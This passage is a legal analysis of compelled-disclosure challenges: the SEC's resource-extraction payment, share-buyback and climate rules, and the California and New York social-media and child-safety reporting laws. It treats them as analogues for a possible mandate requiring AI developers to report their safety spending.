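The conflict minerals rule made companies repeat a phrase that readers could take as an admission of guilt, but other disclosure laws mostly require figures. A safety-spending mandate, for instance, would require AI developers to report the money, staff or computing power they devote to safety work. Two SEC rules resemble such a mandate more closely than the conflict minerals rule does, because both made companies report money they had paid out. One covered payments by oil, gas and mining companies to governments, and the other covered share buybacks.

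Business groups challenged both rules as compelled speech. Courts vacated (set aside) both rules, but neither court found a First Amendment violation. The SEC lost under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal statute that governs how agencies make rules. The APA requires courts to set aside a rule that rests on a legal mistake or is "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the agency did not reason properly from its evidence.

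### Payments by oil, gas and mining companies

Some countries rich in oil or minerals stay poor because officials steal or waste the revenue, a pattern often called the resource curse. Companies and governments had set up a voluntary scheme to expose this, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. Participants gave their payment figures confidentially to an independent reconciler, who published a report. Congress went further in section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which told the SEC to make every oil, gas and mining issuer disclose what it pays to foreign governments and the US federal government. Issuers must report the type and total amount of payments for each project and to each government.

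The SEC adopted its first version, Rule 13q-1, in August 2012. Companies had to file their figures through EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The agency expected compliance to cost them about $1 billion at first and $200 million to $400 million a year after that. The American Petroleum Institute and other trade associations sued, and the aid organisation Oxfam America joined the case to defend the rule.

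### Why the judge did not decide the free speech claim

The associations argued that both section 1504 and the rule compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. Judge Bates (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, vacated the rule in July of that year without ruling on this argument. He had found that the SEC misunderstood how much freedom Congress had given it. Until the agency decided how to use that freedom, he thought it too early to test the statute, because the constitutional answer could depend on which of these designs the SEC chose:

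- Companies report to the SEC alone, and the SEC publishes nothing because it finds a compilation impracticable. In an earlier case, *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit had upheld a duty to report to the SEC under rational basis review, the very easy test for ordinary economic laws, partly because the company had no public audience to address.
- Companies report confidentially, and the SEC writes and publishes a compilation. The Supreme Court had described something similar in *Riley*, the charity fundraising case, when it said that a state may generally publish the financial forms it makes fundraisers file.
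- Companies publish detailed figures themselves in a set format. Two months earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the government could not make employers display a notice on their premises, even though the notice was not ideological.

The judge's distinction is close to the one the Ninth Circuit later drew between government reporting requirements and direct disclosure requirements. Under it, a requirement to disclose the same dollar figure could face almost no First Amendment review or a demanding test, depending on who publishes the figure. The judge did not say which test the SEC's 2012 design would have faced. That design falls awkwardly between the two kinds of requirement, since companies sent their figures to an agency but the public could read each filing as the company wrote it.

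### The SEC's two mistakes in 2012

Some commenters asked the SEC to collect the reports confidentially and publish only a compilation, which would have kept commercially sensitive details private. The SEC refused because it believed Congress required public filing. Bates found no such requirement in the text. Congress had asked for an "annual report" and never used the word "public" in that provision. It separately told the SEC to put a compilation online "to the extent practicable". Elsewhere in the same securities statute, investment managers first file a "report" with the SEC, and some of its contents never become public.

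The SEC argued that a compilation must reproduce every company's figures in full. The judge replied that some compilations, such as a collection of Shakespeare's sonnets, might reproduce everything, but many select and edit. The SEC could therefore publish a version that left out details that would harm a company's competitive position.

At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The SEC could not get that deference because it had assumed that Congress had already made the choice, instead of choosing between two permissible readings itself. The judge left open whether the SEC could require public filing as its own policy.

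The other mistake concerned foreign secrecy laws. Commenters reported that Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar prohibited companies from disclosing these payments. Without an exemption, companies might have to leave those countries and lose tens of billions of dollars. The SEC assumed that the prohibitions existed and accepted that they could add billions to companies' costs, but it refused any exemption. It gave two reasons, and Bates rejected both:

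- The SEC argued that an exemption would be inconsistent with section 1504. But every exemption is inconsistent with the duty it relaxes, and Congress had expressly allowed the SEC to grant exemptions from this part of the statute.
- The SEC feared that other governments would pass secrecy laws to take advantage of an exemption. It could have prevented this by limiting the exemption to the four countries, or to laws already in force on a certain date.

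He added that China and Qatar were not poor countries suffering from the resource curse, so the costs of including them might justify an exemption. His objection was to the SEC's reasoning, and the agency could have refused exemptions again if it had explained, country by country, why the lost information mattered more than the cost.

A judge who finds mistakes like these can either vacate the rule or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. The choice depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. No company had filed a report yet, so vacating the rule caused no disruption.

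### How Congress cancelled the second version

The SEC adopted a new version in June 2016. It still required public reports that named each company, but this time the SEC presented publication as its own decision. The new version also defined a project as the work governed by a single contract, lease or license. The SEC had declined to define the term in 2012.

In February 2017 Congress cancelled this version under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a majority of both houses overturn an agency rule with the president's approval. According to the SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), supporters of the resolution objected to the rule mainly on economic grounds. Representative Hensarling cited an SEC estimate that compliance could cost up to $591 million a year, and warned that state-owned companies in China and Russia could learn American companies' secrets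 from the filings.

Congress did not repeal section 1504, so the SEC still had to write a rule. But under the Congressional Review Act, an agency whose rule has been disapproved may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law authorising it. The Act does not define that phrase, and the SEC found no court decision that explained it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Resource Extraction Payments Final Rule* (2020), the SEC therefore had to carry out the detailed instructions in section 1504, avoid repeating the 2016 rule and fix the problems the court had found in 2013.

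Supporters of the 2016 rule suggested keeping most of it and correcting the cost estimates. Oil and mining companies had since begun reporting under similar laws in Europe and Canada, and the SEC acknowledged that their experience pointed to lower costs and less competitive harm than it had predicted. But it concluded that Congress had disapproved the rule, not the economic analysis published with it, so the duties themselves had to change. To change them enough, it thought it could either hide the companies' names or ask for less detail about each project.

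### The 2020 rule and what companies now file

The SEC kept the names but reduced the detail. A project now means all of a company's work on one type of resource, by one method of extraction, in one state, province or similar region. A company with five unrelated gold mining leases in the same province would have reported five sets of payments under the 2016 rule. If all five are open pits, it now reports one. The SEC's example of a project label is "ER/Zinc/Open Pit/Underground", for a zinc mine in the Erongo region of Namibia that uses both methods.

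| | 2012 rule | 2016 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports public, with company names | Yes, because the SEC thought it had no choice | Yes, by choice | Yes, by choice |
| Meaning of "project" | Undefined | Work under one contract, lease or license | Work defined by resource, method and region |
| Conflict with foreign secrecy law | No exemption | Companies could apply case by case | Exemption, with conditions |
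| What happened | Court vacated it in 2013 | Congress disapproved it in 2017 | First reports fell due in September 2024 |

Opponents replied that a regional total gives citizens too little information. A town with a legal right to a share of one mine's royalties cannot check its share against a figure that combines several mines. The SEC conceded that the 2016 definition might deter more corruption, but treated that as an optional benefit rather than the main purpose of section 1504.

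The SEC agreed to cover smaller payments than it had first proposed. Its draft would have covered only payments of at least $150,000, on projects with total payments of at least $750,000. A study of 4,018 projects already reported in Europe and Canada found that 49 percent would have fallen below the project threshold. The final rule covers any payment, or series of related payments, of $100,000 or more.

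SEC (2020) lists several other concessions to companies. Most small companies are exempt, and so are payments that a foreign law or an existing contract forbids a company to disclose. To use the foreign-law or contract exemption, a company must first try to get permission to disclose, describe its efforts in the report and attach a lawyer's opinion. Companies also "furnish" the report instead of "filing" it, which spares them one form of liability for misleading statements.

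The first reports covered payments made in 2023 and were due on September 26, 2024 (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *New Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due September 26, 2024*), fourteen years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Companies file them on Form SD, which is also used for conflict minerals, but the contents are very different. Latham & Watkins' *New SEC Disclosures for Payments to Governments* describes the report as mainly a table of taxes, royalties, fees and other payments, which companies must submit within 270 days of the end of each financial year. Electronic tags identify the government that received the money, the project, the resource, the method of extraction and the region, according to Troutman's guidance to companies. Companies that already report under recognised foreign rules can attach their foreign report instead.

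The table contains nothing like the phrase "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A company does not have to describe a government as corrupt or explain why it paid. If a court applied Zauderer review to this report, the company would have great difficulty arguing that reporting a royalty payment expresses an opinion.

A challenger would have a better argument that the report is not commercial speech. In the conflict minerals case, Judge Srinivasan thought a report could be commercial speech partly because investors might use it. But the SEC has written that the payment reports are not meant to give investors material information, meaning information important enough to affect an investment decision. It calculated that the average payment for a project under the 2016 definition was $29 million, which is a small amount for a large oil company. Customers also learn nothing from the reports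 about the quality or price of what they buy. The government would have to explain why the rule regulates commerce when the SEC describes its purpose as helping citizens hold governments to account.

### Whether a company's reasons for a buyback are facts

The SEC's buyback rule, adopted in May 2023, required a company to file a table of its daily share repurchases once a quarter and explain why it had made them. The SEC wanted to help investors tell apart two motives for buybacks. Managers may think the share price is too low, which is good news for investors. But they may also want to raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares, which can trigger bonuses for executives.

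The US Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups petitioned the Fifth Circuit directly. Their First Amendment claim challenged only the duty to explain, not the table, even though the table revealed how much the company had spent and when. This is some evidence that business lawyers think mandates to disclose bare spending figures are hard to challenge as compelled speech, but it is not a ruling that such mandates are constitutional.

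Judge Smith (2023), in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC*, rejected the claim in October of that year. Both sides accepted that the rule concerned commercial speech, so the court never decided whether an SEC filing is commercial. It then applied Zauderer review:

1. **Is the explanation purely factual?** The business groups called a company's reasons a subjective opinion about what is good for the business. Smith relied on *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), in which the Fifth Circuit had upheld a Texas law that makes social media companies explain why they remove posts. If those explanations were factual, so were these.
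2. **Is it uncontroversial?** The groups described buybacks as one of the most controversial decisions a company can make. The judge could hardly think of a more controversial subject than social media censorship, and *NetChoice* had treated explanations about that as uncontroversial. He read the Supreme Court's NIFLA decision as putting abortion, and not much else, outside Zauderer review.
3. **Is the duty justified?** Investors did not know why companies were buying shares. The SEC had evidence that the motives varied, which was enough to make the harm to investors "potentially real" rather than hypothetical.
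4. **Is it too burdensome?** Companies could write the explanation in their own words, inside an SEC filing, and say whatever they liked elsewhere. The unlicensed clinics in NIFLA had to put a 29-word government statement in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages.

The last answer is the most convincing, and it would help defend most laws that require a report instead of a warning. The answers about facts and controversy depend almost entirely on the earlier case. The court did not examine how a motive differs from an opinion. Directors may vote for the same buyback for different reasons, and a company has to use judgment to summarise them. The court's reading of "uncontroversial" is much more generous to the government than the Ninth Circuit's in the glyphosate case, decided a week later.

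Smith's First Amendment ruling is now less secure. In July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's *NetChoice* decision because the lower court had not considered the full range of the Texas law's applications. The justices did not hold that explanations of this kind fall outside Zauderer review, but Smith had written that *NetChoice* bound his court only until the Supreme Court said otherwise. A later court could also treat his First Amendment ruling as unnecessary to the result, since the business groups won on other grounds.

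### Why the buyback rule fell anyway

The SEC had told the public that it could not quantify many of the rule's economic effects, and it asked for data that would help. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies suggested three studies:

- measure how much executive pay depends on earnings per share, and whether companies with such pay plans buy back more shares, using existing academic databases
- count the companies whose executives received a bonus only because of a buyback, as researchers had done in Britain
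- compare how investors react to buybacks in countries that require more frequent disclosure

The SEC admitted that it had never considered these suggestions. Smith agreed with the agency that the law does not always require it to quantify costs and benefits. But the SEC had justified not quantifying them by saying that no data were available. Once commenters pointed to available data, it had to use the data or explain why not.

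The court also found that the SEC had not established the rule's benefits, because it had never shown that companies often buy back shares for improper reasons. The SEC argued that it did not need to, since the mere possibility of improper buybacks left investors uncertain. The judge replied that such uncertainty matters in proportion to how likely and how serious improper buybacks are. This principle is sensible, but it puts the SEC in a difficult position because the best evidence of companies' motives might well be the explanations that the rule would have produced.

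The SEC's other claimed benefit was more accurate share prices. Smith found that the SEC contradicted itself by arguing that companies were withholding valuable information because competitors might use it, and then, when it estimated the costs, that the disclosures would reveal little of value to competitors. He also called the rule's requirements "clear as mud", because the SEC warned companies against boilerplate without saying what explanation would be enough.

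The court first gave the SEC 30 days to correct the defects in the rule. On November 22 the SEC asked for an indefinite extension, which the court refused, and on December 1 the SEC admitted that it had not finished. On December 19, in a second opinion in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the court vacated the whole rule, including the table of daily purchases that nobody had challenged on free speech grounds. Vacatur is the default remedy in the Fifth Circuit, and an agency can avoid it only if it has a serious chance of fixing the rule and vacatur would be disruptive. Companies must still provide the less detailed buyback information that SEC annual and quarterly reports have long required (JD Supra, 2023).

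### When administrative law matters more than free speech

In the buyback case, the APA was harder to satisfy than the First Amendment. Smith wrote that the SEC's reasons "may not be enough to survive APA review" but were "more than enough" to justify the disclosure under Zauderer review. Zauderer required the agency to identify a plausible problem, while the APA required it to answer its critics and explain consistently what the rule would achieve. An agency with a thin economic analysis could therefore defeat a First Amendment challenge and still have its rule struck down under the APA.

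An agency has to justify more of a rule when Congress has left more of it to the agency's discretion. In the conflict minerals case, the D.C. Circuit did not require the SEC to show that the rule's benefits were worth the cost, because Congress had ordered the rule. Congress had also ordered the oil and mining rule, but it left the SEC to decide about publication and exemptions, and the SEC lost on those decisions. No statute ordered the buyback rule, so the SEC had to justify having a rule at all. An agency that created a safety-spending mandate under its general powers would have to do the same. AI developers could submit data on what it would cost to separate safety work from other research, and the agency would have to respond.

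An agency that loses under the APA can try again with better reasons, as the SEC did with the oil and mining rule, whereas a First Amendment ruling can prevent any agency or legislature from requiring the same statement. But delay may be nearly as valuable to a company as victory, so business groups have good reason to plead both kinds of claim.

A legislature can avoid the APA problem by putting the reporting duty in a statute in enough detail that no agency has to write rules to complete it. Courts do not review Congress or a state legislature for failing to answer comments or estimate costs. Companies challenging such a law must therefore rely more on constitutional arguments, and the First Amendment is an obvious one.

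## The First Amendment case against the SEC's 2024 climate rule

On March 6, 2024, eleven weeks after the Fifth Circuit vacated the buyback rule, the SEC voted three to two to adopt a much larger rule on climate disclosure. The rule required companies to report figures, as the payments rule had, and to provide written explanations, as the buyback rule had. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, and in *Iowa v. SEC* the two sides argued at length about how far the First Amendment protects companies from compelled disclosures in securities filings.

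### What the rule required

The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), a proposal to repeal the 2024 rule, summarizes what the rule would have required. Companies would have had to describe any climate-related risk that had materially affected their business or was reasonably likely to, and how managers and directors dealt with such risks. A company with a climate target or an internal carbon price (a notional charge on its own emissions, used in planning) would have had to disclose it if it was material. Financial statements would have shown losses above a threshold from storms, floods, wildfires and other severe weather. Larger companies would also have reported their Scope 1 emissions (greenhouse gases from their own operations) and Scope 2 emissions (from the energy they buy), if material. The rule left out Scope 3 emissions, which come from the rest of a company's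 supply and customer chain.

The challengers filed in several appeals courts, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the Eighth Circuit. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) notes that environmental groups also sued, arguing that the rule required too little. Free speech was a secondary claim. The main business brief devoted about seven of its 67 pages to it and most of the rest to the APA and the limits of the SEC's powers.

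### The challengers' route to strict scrutiny

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petitioners' Joint Opening Brief* (2024) argued for strict scrutiny because of the usual presumption against laws that dictate what a speaker must say, and because the required disclosures were political speech. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about union fees, the Supreme Court had named climate change among sensitive political topics. NLPC (2024), an advocacy group with its own petition, similarly objected that companies would have to disclose "controversial climate change views".

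The Chamber then argued that the more lenient tests did not apply. It said an annual report is not commercial speech because it is not an advertisement and does not propose a sale. It also said the disclosures were not purely factual, because a company would have to decide which of its risks were "climate-related" and predict how they might develop. The Chamber compared this to a Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content. The Fifth Circuit had ruled against that law because the ratings required sellers to weigh many factors.

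It also compared the rule to the conflict minerals label, which the D.C. Circuit had struck down partly because it made companies accept blame. The SEC had said the climate disclosures might deter greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental records. The Chamber took this as a sign that activists would use the filings to shame companies and press for more regulation.

The Chamber argued that the rule failed strict scrutiny because the SEC had not shown that a problem existed. It said that securities law already required companies to disclose material climate risks, and that the SEC had not identified any company that had improperly withheld one or any shareholder harmed as a result.

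This is the Chamber's best point, but it weakens the rest of the argument. A company obeying the older duty also has to judge which climate risks matter and how they might affect its business. If those judgments are protected political opinions, the older duty is a First Amendment problem too. Yet in its reply brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) praised that duty and said a properly tailored rule would treat climate risks like all others. Its real complaint was that the SEC had singled out one topic for dozens of pages of detailed questions. That complaint is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim that the government cannot make companies discuss climate risk at all.

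### The SEC's defence

The SEC (2024) replied that Zauderer review applied. It argued that filings are commercial speech under a broader definition in *Central Hudson*, which covers expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. Investors read filings to decide whether to buy, hold or sell shares and how to vote them.

The Chamber answered that the Supreme Court had since preferred the narrower definition of commercial speech, speech that proposes a transaction. It added that the interests involved were not solely economic, since the Sierra Club and other environmental groups supported the rule. The second argument is weak, because a group's reasons for supporting a rule do not change what investors do with the information. The Chamber had also accepted, in its challenge to the buyback rule a year earlier, that the explanations in an SEC filing were commercial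 speech.

On whether the disclosures were factual, the parties disagreed item by item:

| Disclosure | Challengers' objection | SEC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The figures rest on assumptions and can mislead | The methods are well established, and an estimate can still be factual |
| Risks likely to affect the business | Companies must speculate, including about future government policy | These are conclusions drawn from facts the company knows |
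| Losses from severe weather | Companies must link weather to climate change | Companies report the cost and need not state the cause |
| Targets and carbon prices | Companies must explain politically sensitive choices | The duty applies only to companies that have adopted them |

The SEC has a stronger argument than its challengers on weather losses, because the rule covered severe weather regardless of its cause. The emissions figures also fit Zauderer review well. Future risks are a harder case, because a coal producer that expects tighter regulation has to guess what legislators will do, and a reader may take the guess as a political statement. But companies make similar guesses about taxes and tariffs in their filings, and the Fifth Circuit had accepted even a company's motives for a buyback as factual.

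The SEC argued that a fact does not become controversial just because it relates to a subject people argue about. The rule required companies to disclose information about their own business, without having to say whether climate change was real or what anyone should do about it. It also let companies use their own words, whereas the conflict minerals rule had prescribed a phrase. That is a strong answer to the charge that the climate rule forced companies to confess guilt. In its reply, the Chamber cited two Ninth Circuit rulings against California laws on social media and children's online safety, both issued after the SEC filed its brief.

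The parties also disagreed about which government interests can justify compelled disclosure. The Chamber quoted Brett Kavanaugh, who as a D.C. Circuit judge had written in the meat label case that an interest in giving consumers information cannot be enough, because it would justify every disclosure law. The SEC pointed out that Kavanaugh had still voted to uphold the labels, based on the government's long history of supporting American manufacturers. The SEC said its own interest in informing investors went back to the securities laws of the 1930s. It had found that companies' existing climate disclosures were inconsistent, hard to compare and often boilerplate.

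The SEC argued that if Zauderer review did not apply, the rule would survive intermediate scrutiny for much the same reasons. It also asked the court to strike down only the items that failed, rather than the whole rule. That request made sense because some parts of the rule were much more factual than others.

### Whether securities filings are a class of their own

The SEC also argued that communications about securities might be a distinct kind of speech, over which the government has at least as much power as it has over advertising. This argument did not require the court to classify a filing as commercial speech.

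The idea comes mainly from *S.E.C. v. Wall Street Pub. Institute, Inc* (Silberman, 1988), a case about *Stock Market Magazine*, which had a circulation of about 15,000 and ran seven or eight admiring profiles of companies in each issue. Some of the companies wrote the articles themselves, others paid publicists to write them, and many bought reprints or advertising from the magazine. Federal law requires a publisher to disclose any payment it receives from a company in return for describing that company's securities. The SEC asked for an injunction to make the magazine comply, and a district court refused on First Amendment grounds.

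The D.C. Circuit reversed. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which opposed Supreme Court review, says that the SEC had defended the injunction as a regulation of commercial speech. Judge Silberman declined to classify the articles that way, holding instead that speech about buying and selling securities "forms a distinct category of communications". He reasoned that if the First Amendment fully protected such speech, the government could not regulate the securities market at all.

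The result was more cautious than that language. A court could order the magazine to disclose advertising and reprint purchases that companies had made in exchange for coverage, but not to disclose that it had printed articles the companies supplied for free, because judges would then be supervising editorial decisions. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to determine what the payments had been for.

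The SEC and its supporters drew on other authorities too:

- In *Ohralik* (1978), a case about lawyers soliciting clients, the Supreme Court mentioned the exchange of information about securities as something the government regulates without offending the First Amendment.
- In *Full Value Advisors* (2011), the D.C. Circuit wrote that securities regulation calls for different applications of First Amendment principles.
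- In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a limit on registering people's names as trademarks without applying heightened scrutiny, partly because such limits had always coexisted with the First Amendment. The SEC said the same of securities disclosure and traced it to a British statute of 1844 that required a "full and fair" balance sheet.

Norton (2023), in the Notre Dame Law Review, offers a theory that fits the last of these. The Supreme Court now identifies exceptions to ordinary First Amendment review by looking for a long regulatory tradition. Norton finds one in how securities law addresses information asymmetry, where a company knows more than the people dealing with it.

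None of this settles which test a court should use. Silberman wrote that the government's power over securities speech is "at least as broad" as its power over commercial speech, which sets only a minimum. His case also involved readers who might have mistaken paid publicity for journalism, whereas the climate rule did not depend on anyone having been misled. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit refused to relax its review of the conflict minerals label merely because the requirement was in a securities law.

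The historical argument depends on how broadly a court describes the tradition. Companies have long had to publish information that helps investors value their shares, but requirements to publish greenhouse gas emissions are much more recent. The SEC's case was strongest where the rule required a company to show that an item was financially material, and weakest for the board oversight disclosure, which applied whether or not the risks were material.

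### What strict scrutiny would mean for financial reporting

If a filing is not commercial speech because it does not propose a transaction, then neither is a balance sheet. Nor are statements about executive pay and major contracts, which are among the 32 items that Congress listed in the Securities Act of 1933 for companies selling securities to the public. The SEC would have to show that each disclosure requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

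A bank could object to publishing an estimate of how many of its loans will go bad. The estimate is a prediction about borrowers and the economy, so it is no more purely factual than a prediction about flood damage. The bank could argue that the government should instead prosecute fraud or let investors ask for the figures they want. It could even quote the SEC, which wrote in its 2026 proposal that investors often demand extra information and that companies may supply it voluntarily.

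The Chamber accepted that protecting investors from fraud or other material risks was at least arguably a compelling interest, and a judge might well uphold the core of financial reporting on that basis. But the government would have to defend each rule separately, with evidence that nothing milder would work, and companies could challenge any accounting rule they disliked.

That is a good reason to doubt that strict scrutiny applies to filings in general, but a weaker reason to give the SEC latitude on every subject. A court could review financial items leniently and still apply a stricter test to Judge Randolph's example, a duty to report directors' political ideologies.

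### Why no court has decided the claim

The SEC itself suspended the rule on April 4, 2024, until the Eighth Circuit finished its review. The two sides had filed their main briefs by September, but the court never ruled on their arguments. In February 2025, after the change of administration, Uyeda (2025) announced in *Acting Chairman Statement on Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* that the agency would reconsider its position in the litigation.

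On March 27, 2025, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. In a letter the same day, the SEC (2025) told the judges that they would not need to reach the First Amendment claims if they set the rule aside on other grounds. The District of Columbia and a group of states, which had joined the case to support the rule, still defended it.

In July 2025 the SEC asked the Eighth Circuit to rule anyway, according to Law360's *State of Iowa, et al v. SEC*. A ruling against the rule would have spared the agency the work of repealing it. The court refused in September, and ESG Today's *SEC Launches Formal Process to Rescind Corporate Climate Reporting Rules* quotes the judges as saying that the agency was responsible for deciding whether to repeal, change or defend its own rule. They paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through formal rulemaking or defended it again.

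In a letter of May 7, 2026, the SEC (2026) told the court that it would not resume its defence of the rule, and on June 3 it published a proposal to repeal the whole rule. It argued that it had lacked the power to adopt the rule and that the rule was bad policy, chiefly because of its cost. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the public had until August 3 to comment. The SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote by early December 2026, so the rule remains suspended but not repealed.

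No court has ruled on the speech claim in *Iowa v. SEC*. The SEC's repeal proposal confirms that the Eighth Circuit has not decided any of the challengers' arguments, and the cases will probably become moot if the repeal goes through. The briefs are a useful guide to what each side would argue next time, but neither side can cite the case as precedent. Companies had more success getting rulings in challenges to state laws, which a new SEC majority could not withdraw.

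## Social media reports and child-safety assessments in California and New York

The two California rulings that the Chamber of Commerce cited in its reply brief against the climate rule came from the Ninth Circuit in August and September 2024. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day, and Judge Milan Smith (not the Judge Smith who wrote the Fifth Circuit's buyback ruling) wrote both opinions. The cases challenged laws that required technology companies to write reports for the California attorney general. The court applied strict scrutiny in each case and held that the challenger would probably win. In August 2026, a federal judge in New York applied the lenient test to a law much like one of the California laws and dismissed the challenge.

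### What companies had to write about harm to children

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new service or feature, a business had to complete a data protection impact assessment, a report on the risks to children from the way it manages data. Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, lists the questions a business had to address if they applied:

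- Could the design expose children to harmful, or potentially harmful, content?
- Could it lead to harmful contacts, or let someone exploit a child through them?
- Could it allow children to witness, take part in or be subject to harmful conduct?
- Could the service's algorithms or targeted advertising harm children?
- Does the service use design features to increase, sustain or extend use, and how?
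- Does it collect or process children's sensitive personal information, and how and why?

The business then had to document any risk of "material detriment" to children and make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risk before children used the service. The attorney general could demand copies but had to keep them confidential. The Act set penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued.

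California argued that the assessment was incidental to its regulation of data, and that a company could measure the risk of exposure to harmful material without giving an opinion on what was harmful. The state's own example undermined the second argument. In it, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service profiles the student and shows more content on the subject. To decide whether this is a risk, the company has to decide which content about eating disorders harms children.

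California also relied on the confidentiality of the reports. In the oil and mining case, Judge Bates thought that a report to an agency alone might face almost no First Amendment review. Smith replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech. He added that secrecy makes the duty to report less burdensome but also less useful, since the public cannot read the reports.

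### Why the court called companies "censors for the State"

The required plan weakened California's case the most. A company that identified a risk of exposure to harmful content had to address it, and the obvious remedy was to block the content. The court held that this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". It compared the Act to a Dallas ordinance, reviewed by the Supreme Court in 1968, that required cinemas to tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

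The court found that the assessments were not commercial speech because they were not advertisements, companies had no clear economic motive to write them, and they required opinions on public controversies that went well beyond the companies' own products. Much of the supposed harm would also come from other people's speech. The American Civil Liberties Union had pointed out that many kinds of material can distress a child, including news about school shootings and a friend's post about a breakup. Applying strict scrutiny, the court said the state could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and relied on existing criminal law.

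But Smith's ruling does not prohibit all mandatory risk reporting. Under a separate California privacy regulation, businesses that handle the personal information of at least ten million consumers a year must disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct it. Smith called those counts "purely factual" and very different from an opinion about harm. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk "might not create a problem", and he did not decide whether an assessment limited to the last two questions on the list would survive.

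### What X had to report about hate speech and disinformation

The second case concerned AB 587, which California also enacted in 2022. It requires social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service publicly and report to the attorney general twice a year. A company that leaves out or misstates material information risks a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

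X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, asked a federal district court to block the law. The judge refused in December 2023. He applied Zauderer review, reasoning that companies only had to identify their existing policies and that a connection to a controversial issue does not make a report controversial. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) reversed that decision for some parts of the report.

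| What a company had to disclose | Result on appeal |
|---|---|
| Terms of service, posted publicly, with the process for flagging content | Not part of the appeal |
| Current terms and any changes, sent to the state | Undecided |
| How automated systems enforce the terms, and when people review the results | Undecided |
| How the company responds to user complaints and removes content or users | Undecided |
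| Whether and how the terms define six kinds of content: racism or hate speech, extremism, false information, harassment, political interference from abroad, and drug distribution | Blocked |
| Existing policies meant to address those categories | Blocked |
| Numbers of posts flagged, acted on and removed, with views, shares, appeals and reversals, broken down by category | Blocked |

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the blocked items. Law professor Goldman (2024) thought in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that even the duty to post terms of service had serious constitutional defects. X "ultimately prevailed" in the California case, according to Engadget's *X sues New York over hate speech disclosure law*.

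### Why the reports were not commercial speech

Smith found that the reports did not meet the usual definition of commercial speech because they did not propose a transaction. The Ninth Circuit had previously extended that definition to sales solicitations, contract negotiations and warnings on retail products, all of which, he explained, communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. X's terms of service might do so too, but the report went further by conveying whether the company believed certain categories of speech should be defined and banned.

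The reports also failed at least two of the three Bolger factors, since they were not advertisements and X had no economic motive for writing them. California called the law a transparency measure about a product. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a company's view on whether posts about election fraud are misinformation is a political opinion, even if the company has written it into a policy.

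He also rejected the idea that speech is commercial whenever it might help someone choose a platform. On that theory, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, and courts would review the requirement under a more lenient test. Judge Randolph had used nearly the same example against the SEC ten years earlier.

California did not try to defend the blocked items under strict scrutiny. Smith suggested two milder measures but did not promise that either would be constitutional. The state could require a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them.

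Smith's reasoning is stronger for the definitions than for the numbers. A platform whose rules ban "abuse" has to decide whether that amounts to a policy on hate speech, and the categories the state chose are mostly politically contentious. Whatever X reported, some users would have attacked it for removing too much and others for removing too little. But Smith hardly explained why the number of posts a company removed or appeals it received is an opinion, writing only that the report would also convey how the company had applied its policies. A sample of removed posts, which he offered as a milder alternative, could reveal more about the company's political judgment than a total would.

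### What remains of the Texas and Florida rulings

The district judge in X's case had followed two federal appeals courts that applied Zauderer review to platform disclosures in 2022. The Fifth Circuit reviewed a Texas law that required platforms to disclose how they moderate and promote content and to publish general statistics. The Eleventh Circuit reviewed a Florida law that required platforms to publish their moderation standards and any changes to their rules. Smith distinguished both rulings because neither law made companies address named, controversial categories of speech. He acknowledged that the rulings might be relevant to the parts of AB 587 he left undecided.

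By then neither ruling was binding, because the Supreme Court had vacated both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Both cases were facial challenges, which seek to block a law in general rather than as it applies to one company. A court hearing such a challenge must work out everything the law covers, then compare its unconstitutional applications with the rest, which the lower courts had not done. The justices told the lower courts to ask whether the duties to explain individual removals unduly burden expression, which is part of the Zauderer test. Other judges can still find the two rulings persuasive, but the Supreme Court also confirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices, which helps a company argue that explaining those choices is a burden.

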